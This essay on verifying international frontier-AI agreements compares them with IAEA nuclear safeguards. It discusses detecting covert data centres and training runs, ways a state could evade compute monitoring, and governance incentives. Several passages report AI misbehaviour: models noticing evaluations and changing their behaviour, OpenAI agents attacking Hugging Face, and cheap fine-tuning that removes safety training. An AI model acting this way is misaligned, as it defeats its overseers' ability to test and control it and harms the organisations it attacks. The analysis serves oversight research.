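Inspectors could also search for data centres in electricity records, if the national utility cooperates. A data centre draws heavy power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. Inspectors could therefore use a large, steady load to decide where to look, but not as proof that anyone is training AI.

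These figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A government could build a site underground or disguise it as another kind of plant, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out even a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The seabed is a less promising hiding place. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s underwater would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which is hardly possible inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spares instead, but the shipyards and cable-laying vessels it needed would be visible during construction.

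### Training runs

Inspectors need to know what a data centre has been used for, as well as where it is. Governments have so far relied on companies to tell them how data centres are used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of checking the amount of training compute that companies report.

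Baker and colleagues set out what such checks would have to achieve. The party under inspection, which may be a company or a government, first declares its large computing clusters and what it runs on them. The inspecting party then has to establish four things:

1. The declared work really happened as described.
2. The declared work complied with the rules, for example because the model passed the required safety tests.
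3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips that add up to one.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. But a cheat needs only one gap, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to be the weakest. The IAEA had the same weakness before the Additional Protocol.

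Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle perform all four checks, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Rival states would have to trust the chips, and owners might have to replace millions of existing ones |
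| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Engineers still need a way to match this traffic to the declared work, and the best taps require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Inspectors need to know how much power the declared work should use and to recognise faked results |
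| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees on agreed subjects | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

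The first three layers still need substantial research. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect a determined state could get around these layers until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them. The last three layers need little new technology, so governments could start using them much sooner.

The third layer comes closest to nuclear accounting. Inspectors estimate how much work a data centre's chips did, subtract the work its operator declared, and investigate the difference. To check that the declared work was real, they repeat randomly chosen parts of it and see whether they get about the same result.

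### What researchers added in 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to working. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature. These include counters inside chips that record every operation and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. An agency founded now could therefore wait five and a half to eight years for them.

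Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data, while the inspectors keep the fingerprints and later pick some at random. The operator then has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

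Random checks can catch small amounts of cheating. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the data centre handles. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway is meant to stop an operator from getting a secretly trained model out through the cables, though it cannot prevent the training itself. It works only if inspectors also make sure that nobody carries the data out by hand or sends it over a hidden connection.

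Other researchers have tried to recognise training from its electricity use. According to Ansari, earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the data centres' operators were cooperating. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a harder test, in which researchers measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, the running of a finished model. An improved detector still caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases, even though it had not been trained on the disguise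 being tested.

This is encouraging, but a data centre has thousands of chips doing different things at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a meter for a whole data centre, though it uses simulated power readings. Detecting training also does not show whether it is allowed. Baker and colleagues consider such classification a useful supplement that could not complete any of the four checks by itself.

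### Could a country hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP?

Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in secret. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at most, and chips rarely reach their maximum in practice. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴, or 40 per cent of that, the run takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. The developer could finish in 100 days with about 29,000 chips.

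Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with servers and networking. On the same basis, a site with 29,000 chips would need about 20 MW for the chips and 43 MW in total, or about 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity over 100 days.

A company that put up an ordinary building for this would probably be found, because the site would draw about four times as much power as the smallest data centres that satellites can reliably detect. A government has more options. It could build the data centre inside an industrial complex that already uses a lot of power, or it could use fewer chips for longer. With 9,600 chips, the run would take 300 days and the site would be close to the detection limit. The chips might also go unnoticed, because 29,000 is only 3 per cent of the million or so that may be unaccounted for.

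Hiding the run in a declared data centre would be harder. A centre with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days in 100 days, and the secret run would use 29 per cent of them. Inspectors should be able to detect a gap of that size even with rough accounting.

### What better algorithms do to a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the same capability takes a ninth of the compute after two years. The developer then needs about 3,200 chips for 100 days. The site draws about 5 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably.

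The secret run also becomes easier to hide in the declared data centre, because it now takes only 3.2 per cent of the available chip-days. If inspectors can account for the centre's work only to within 5 per cent, they can't tell whether a 3.2 per cent gap is a secret run or measurement error. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plants.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, which is uncertain. The table shows what would happen to the same run after two years at four assumed rates.

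| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,200 | 11 MW |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 5 MW |
| 5 times | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |

A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover any of these four runs, although each would produce a model as capable as the one the threshold was meant to cover. Better chips make the problem worse because the developer needs fewer of them.

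The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel do this whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. But a lower threshold would cover more developers and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors enforcing the lowest limit would need to be able to find a few hundred chips.

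An agency therefore could not keep a given capability out of reach forever by counting compute. Baker and colleagues accept this, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models so that governments understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. How much time this would give governments depends on how fast algorithms improve.

### Training in many places, and compute spent later

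A developer can also divide a training run among several sites. The 29,000 chips could sit in 29 buildings with 1,000 chips each, and no building would stand out in a satellite picture. The sites would have to exchange data during training, which slows it down, but researchers are getting better at training over slow connections.

Chip records would still help, because someone has to buy and install the 29,000 chips wherever they end up. Whistleblowers would help too, since more sites usually mean more staff. Both methods would be much weaker against a network of thousands of home computers. Most proposals track only specialised AI chips, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such a network would undermine the three technical layers.

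Compute spent after the main training run is even harder to monitor. Developers improve a finished model with further training on particular tasks, and they can often get better answers by letting it work longer on each problem. A threshold that counts only the original run excludes both. One of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten sets a numerical limit on later training, at 10²³ FLOP. At the speed assumed above, 29 chips could do that much training in 100 days, and 1,000 chips could do it in three days. Only someone with access to the developer's records or staff would be likely to notice it.

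Serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, so inspectors could account for it in much the same way as training. But someone who already has a powerful model may be able to do harm with a small number of chips. Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and say it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at that scale to be dangerous.

### Testing the models themselves

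Governments care about compute mainly because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. An agency would probably want to test the model directly, but tests usually come late. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. Inspectors can count chips earlier, before training begins.

A capability test is also harder to interpret than a measurement of plutonium's mass, because its result depends on the questions, the tools the model may use and the tester's skill. If a model fails to design a cyberattack, it may be incapable of doing so, or the tester may not have known how to get it to succeed. Tests are therefore much better evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. Al Ramiah and colleagues also object that tests for known dangers miss the ones nobody has thought of. They would keep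 compute as the trigger and use tests to adjust the threshold.

AI inspectors would need to know about as much as the developer's own staff to judge whether a test was thorough, whereas a nuclear inspector can verify a stock of plutonium without being able to design a reactor. If AI inspectors relied on the developer to choose the tests and explain the results, they would be checking little more than the developer's paperwork. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them work for the companies under inspection.

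Unlike plutonium, a model may also behave differently during an inspection. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to the model and its training records does not solve the problem. Inspectors could compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but only if the operator shared those records.

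Inspectors could more easily confirm that the model they tested is the one the company is using. To catch a company that submits a cautious version for testing and sells a different one, they could take a random sample of the answers customers received and try to reproduce them with the tested model. Small technical variations make answers difficult to reproduce exactly, but inspectors could at least settle the question by measurement.

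### How developers work

An agency could also examine whether a company follows its own safety and security procedures. Inspectors could count the tests it ran, the incidents it reported and the people with access to its models. They could compare its security with a published scale. The research organization RAND defines five levels of protection against theft. The third should stop most criminal groups, and according to Belfield, no AI company had reached it in 2024.

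A company can easily produce records of following a procedure that it ignores in practice. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are well suited to checking such procedures, because most staff can see whether their employer follows them. They recommend regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer or government cannot easily keep potential whistleblowers away. A programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

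Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A secret shared by that many people is hard to keep, although a government could limit a forbidden project to a small group and watch its members closely. The number of people needed may also fall as AI systems take over more of AI development. Having fewer potential whistleblowers would be a serious loss, because whistleblowers are among the few safeguards that an agency could use immediately.

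### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Thorough verification requires access to what companies and governments most want to protect. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, a developer's declaration would include its model weights, training data and code. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself. IAEA inspectors also see industrial secrets, but copying those secrets would not give them a reactor.

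Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors and the developer share a small, guarded computing centre. The inspectors supply the computers and make sure nobody tampers with them. The developer brings its data and controls everything that leaves the building. The computers run the agreed tests and release only a short result, possibly just "pass" or "fail". Inspectors would need more detail to investigate further, and each additional answer could reveal something confidential.

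Some chips already support confidential computing, which lets an approved program work on encrypted data without showing it to either side. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It is unclear whether the technology would withstand attacks by a determined state, since researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chips, sometimes on small budgets.

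Power meters seem less intrusive because they do not record the data a computer processes. However, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites work on stealing a model's design by measuring a computer's power use. An agency might therefore have to accept less detailed readings than its engineers would like.

Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so a government might agree to declare where its military data centres are and how many chips they contain. It would be much less willing to let foreign inspectors repeat part of a classified calculation. But if the treaty exempted military sites from checks on what the chips were doing, a government that wanted to train a forbidden model could do it there.

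## Whether the comparison with nuclear energy holds

AI inspectors would have less reliable measurements than the ones nuclear inspectors get by weighing plutonium. But the IAEA has also depended on political conditions that have nothing to do with measurement. People who argue from the IAEA to an AI agency rely on five premises, usually without spelling them out:

1. The main powers agree that the danger is grave.
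2. The dangerous activity needs a scarce input that inspectors can detect.
3. Few actors can carry it out.
4. Inspectors can tell permitted activity from forbidden activity.
5. Violations have consequences.

If the first premise is false, governments are unlikely to found an agency. If the second, third or fourth is false, its inspectors will miss things that matter. If the fifth is false, a government that breaks the rules can ignore the inspectors' findings.

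### How researchers use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover international security, international institutions, domestic safety regulation and the early years of nuclear technology. Most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA as a model, and many conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake.

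Hatz still considers the comparison useful, because most of these researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence or look for policies that failed, rather than seeking a template. Some revive drastic ideas, such as international control of the whole technology, which are easier to discuss because governments once took them seriously.

This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little support to an AI inspectorate. Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, which may have excluded some of the sharper critics. A comparison can also be a good source of ideas even if an institution based on it would not work.

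### Agreement about the danger

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody had to persuade governments that nuclear weapons were dangerous. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) concluded from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. Stewart thought nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to catastrophe. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) also saw no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk, and they thought talk of one distracted governments from the harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

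Belfield replies that the key governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. Testers can measure how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack without settling whether AI could end humanity.

The events of 2026 have weakened the 2023 objection. Loss of control stopped being hypothetical in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima, however, and Yann LeCun still sees such incidents as engineering failures. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that the result could be catastrophic.

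Even in the nuclear case, agreement about the danger was not enough to secure cooperation. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same work argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. If that is right, the United States and China would also have to believe that restraint in AI leaves each of them better off.

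Governments could found an international AI agency without being on good terms. They founded the IAEA during a tense phase of the Cold War, as Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson add the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Reagan administration rejected the idea of such a panel in 1985 and helped to found it in 1988.

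### A scarce input

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, and these leave traces that inspectors can measure. Afina and Lewis object that AI is essentially software, so the IAEA's methods would not work. Belfield answers that this is true of a finished model, but that training one takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. Belfield is right about frontier training, at least for now, because inspectors could count chips and find most large data centres.

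*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a stronger version of the objection. It compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that chips probably do not qualify, because smugglers already take advanced Nvidia chips to China and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up.

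According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that is about 5,300 chips, less than a fifth of the 29,000 that a developer would need to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. It would take five or six networks of this size to supply a frontier project on that schedule.

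Chips are in one way a better means of control than plutonium, because they go out of date. A state can store plutonium for decades, but an AI developer has to keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier, so the countries that make chips can still apply pressure after the first sale.

They lose that power once someone publishes or steals a finished model, because anyone who has the model can copy it, whereas a country that obtained a nuclear bomb could not copy the bomb. Safety training offers little protection. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised it with ten specially designed training examples for less than $0.20. The method worked even on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers adapt.

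The critics' case on this point has become stronger since 2023. Running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. In February 2026, the Qwen3.5 family of open-weight models included small versions with official instructions for running them on users' own machines. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for controlling chips.

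### A small number of developers

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons because dozens of companies develop it and no government has a monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge. It reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

Private ownership is the smaller problem. The IAEA also deals with privately owned plants through the governments that regulate them. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the rule in the Outer Space Treaty that makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

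The number of developers depends on which models an agency covers. Belfield would concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, and expects the cost of training to keep almost everyone else from building frontier models. If past trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power. The containment failures reported in 2026 are consistent with this, since they involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but smaller developers may have had failures that they didn't notice or disclose.

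But many people can do harm with a model they could not have trained. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone can download models only one generation behind the best. The AI Frontiers critics add that if such models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the best models will prevent few of the uses that matter.

The third premise is therefore true when a new capability first appears and becomes false as others catch up. An agency would be worth more if catching up took five years than if it took six months.

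### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Klyman and Piliero see a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear technology, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. They see no such line in AI, because a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is not always clear. France separates plutonium, which can be used in weapons, from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and enrichment plants can serve both civilian and military purposes. IAEA inspectors deal with this overlap by checking whether declared material is still where it should be, which they can do without knowing what a government intends.

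An AI agency could do something similar. If a treaty required developers to declare every training run above a threshold and test the resulting model, inspectors could check whether a company had done both without deciding whether the model was peaceful. One work in Hatz's review also recommends designing permitted and restricted systems so that inspectors can tell them apart.

Any compute threshold for AI would be somewhat arbitrary. The IAEA's significant quantity marks a real step, because a country's first bomb transforms its position. Critics writing in AI Frontiers argue that AI has no equivalent step, because a slightly better model is only slightly more useful. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶, so governments might find it hard to justify severe penalties for exceeding a limit of 10²⁶. The critics grant that superintelligence could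 give its first owner a lasting advantage, but consider the idea unproven.

Klyman and Piliero would restrict what states do with AI rather than the technology itself. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement limits how the two navies operate near each other but leaves each free to build the ships it wants. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. The United States and China could likewise agree to limit the use of AI in influence operations and to notify each other of dangerous incidents and large training runs.

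Other critics also propose alternatives. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases and audits on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with an international body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The AI Frontiers critics also mention the FDA, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the models for certifying jurisdictions. None of these proposals is a case against international oversight. The FDA is stricter than the IAEA in one respect, because it can keep a product off the market.

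### What happened when states broke the rules

The IAEA leaves punishment to governments. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) argues from the agency's record that enforcement often depends on what the great powers want. In some cases inspectors missed a violation, and in others governments knew about one and did not stop it. Better instruments would solve only the first problem.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while the government pursued a weapons programme elsewhere. They learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to give it up, and the IAEA oversaw its dismantling. Afina and Lewis treat Iraq as the one exception to an "extraordinarily successful" safeguards record.

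In 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. They were right, but the United States invaded anyway. Backovsky and Bryson cite ElBaradei's stand as proof of the IAEA's independence, which they consider one of its main lessons for AI. Independence allowed the agency to stand by its finding, but not to make a great power accept it.

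In 1992, the IAEA's samples did not match North Korea's declaration of its plutonium. The agency asked for a special inspection in 1993, and the government refused. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy more than a decade earlier, but neither negotiations nor sanctions stopped the programme.

Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. According to Wasil, Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The programme was detected late, but enforcement worked until the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed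 its own sanctions.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void ten weeks later, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

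Britain, France and Germany restored older UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, using a veto-proof procedure linked to the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and China do not recognise the move. The IAEA Board took longer to act on its own finding of non-compliance. In June 2026, it demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It referred Iran on 9 September, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with 8 abstentions.

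The UN Security Council is unlikely to take concrete action on Iran because Russia and China can veto it, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA's referral of Iran "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China voted against the agenda, as Anews reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The meeting went ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

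In its 13 November report, the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It did not find that Iran had diverted any. But the unverified stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and nobody outside Iran knows how much of that survived the bombing. The 440.9 kg could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

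Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that the country's alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came the day before the first strike. They are a better explanation for the inspectors' loss of access, and the IAEA accepts that they created an unprecedented situation. Before the attacks, the agency could say how much enriched uranium Iran had.

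Inspectors seem unlikely to regain access soon. At the Board's November meeting, Iran, Russia and China said inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr power station. Iranian members of parliament have discussed leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the head of parliament's national security committee says parliament could quickly pass the necessary law if the country's leaders decided to leave.

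The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention and can inspect a suspected violator at 12 hours' notice. In 2021, it suspended some of Syria's rights after finding that Bashar al-Assad's government had broken the convention. Wasil writes that stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. By that November, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

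| Case | Did the inspectors detect it? | Did governments act? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Yes, after the Gulf War |
| North Korea | Yes, from 1992 | Yes, but talks and sanctions failed |
| Iran until 2018 | Late, after whistleblowers came forward | Yes, until the United States left the deal |
| Iran since 2025 | Yes, but they then lost access | Yes, but the powers are divided and the violation continues |
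| Syria | Yes | Partly: the OPCW suspended some rights, but the Security Council blocked more |
| Russia | No official OPCW investigation by November 2024 | The United States imposed sanctions |

Better detection would have helped with Iraq and with Iran's early programme. In most of the other cases, governments knew enough to act but could not agree on a response, or chose one that failed. The events of 2026 have therefore strengthened Wasil's objection.

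A list of violators makes the system look worse than it is, because it leaves out governments that never tried to cheat. The IAEA reached safeguards conclusions for 179 states in its latest annual round, and nobody can count how many of them would have cheated without the risk of discovery. Wasil does not reject an AI agreement. States often comply fairly well with international agreements for decades, and a temporary agreement on AI could give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems.

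An AI agency might also have a penalty that does not depend on the Security Council. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT's export rules, under which members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. A country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind in AI. Only a few governments would have to take part, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

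### The countries an AI agency could not exempt

The IAEA has never had to enforce comprehensive safeguards against the United States or China, because the NPT does not require them of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. This is unequal, but it fits the treaty's aim of stopping more countries from getting the bomb, since those five already had it.

An AI agency that copied this exemption would have little left to inspect, since the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to figures Gomes cites.

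Whether that would matter depends on which danger the agency is meant to prevent. If it is meant to stop terrorists or hostile governments from acquiring a capability that the leading countries already have, an NPT for AI makes some sense, provided the leading countries also keep their models from being stolen or published. If it is meant to stop developers from losing control of their most advanced systems, the exemption leaves out the countries where this is most likely to happen first, including the United States, home of the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

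The exemption would also cause resentment. Belfield concedes that a Secure Chips Agreement could be criticised, as the NPT is, for dividing the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could object to losing access.

If the agency did cover the leading countries, it would have to enforce its rules against them. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council action against itself. Chip restrictions would be little use against the United States, which is one of the suppliers. They would work somewhat better against China, but American export controls already deny it the most advanced chips, so it has less to lose. Belfield suggests that China could instead earn better access to chips by accepting verification.

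For these two countries, the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better precedent than the NPT. The Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, so under the agreements of the early 1970s each side checked the other with its own satellites and intelligence. Neither needed an international agency to punish the other, because each could stop complying if it caught the other cheating. The two governments also cooperated on safety. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared the technology behind permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

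A similar arrangement for AI between the United States and China would leave out every other country that a dangerous model could harm. Those countries would have to rely on American and Chinese intelligence about each other, unless both governments also let an international agency in.

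## Why states would join, and where governments stand

No government has to join an AI agency, and inspections cost money and expose secrets. The IAEA persuaded states to join partly by offering help with nuclear technology. An AI agency would also need to offer states something in return. Much of what governments said about the idea in late 2026 makes sense given what each could gain or lose.

### The nuclear bargain

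President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He wanted the countries with nuclear material to give some of it to the agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity generation, medicine and farming. The IAEA never became a fuel supplier on that scale, and industrial countries mostly sold reactors and fuel directly. But the principle survived: countries could have the civilian technology if they accepted checks on how they used it.

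The NPT made this a treaty obligation. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of every party to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In return, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards and promise not to acquire such weapons. Article III forbids parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless the material comes under safeguards, so a country that refused all inspections would struggle to buy a reactor. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five parties that have them have not kept that promise.

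The main objection to the bargain is that civilian help also teaches countries much of what they need to build a bomb. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India already had the knowledge and built more reactors and, later, an arsenal.

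India never joined the NPT, and CIRUS was not under IAEA safeguards. Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor, before the IAEA existed. So the case is better evidence against giving technology away without inspections than against combining help with inspections. It is still a warning for AI, because a supplier that stops deliveries cannot take back what the recipient has learned.

### What an AI agency could offer

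Advanced chips are the most obvious incentive, because no country can train a frontier model without them. The agency would own none and would depend on governments and companies to provide or pay for them. One French plan combined such help with regulation. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards.

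Access to models is a weaker incentive, since companies already sell it and some developers publish their models for free. But governments and companies under attack may want models with fewer restrictions than those on general sale. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). An agency could vet hospitals, banks and power companies in its member states and vouch for them to developers. But a model that finds security holes for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so the agency would face the same problem as the countries that exported reactors.

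The agency could also help members test models in their own languages. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Developers in California have little commercial reason to test for this, and few of the countries concerned could do it alone.

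Finally, an agency could pass on warnings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for fast incident reporting and for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

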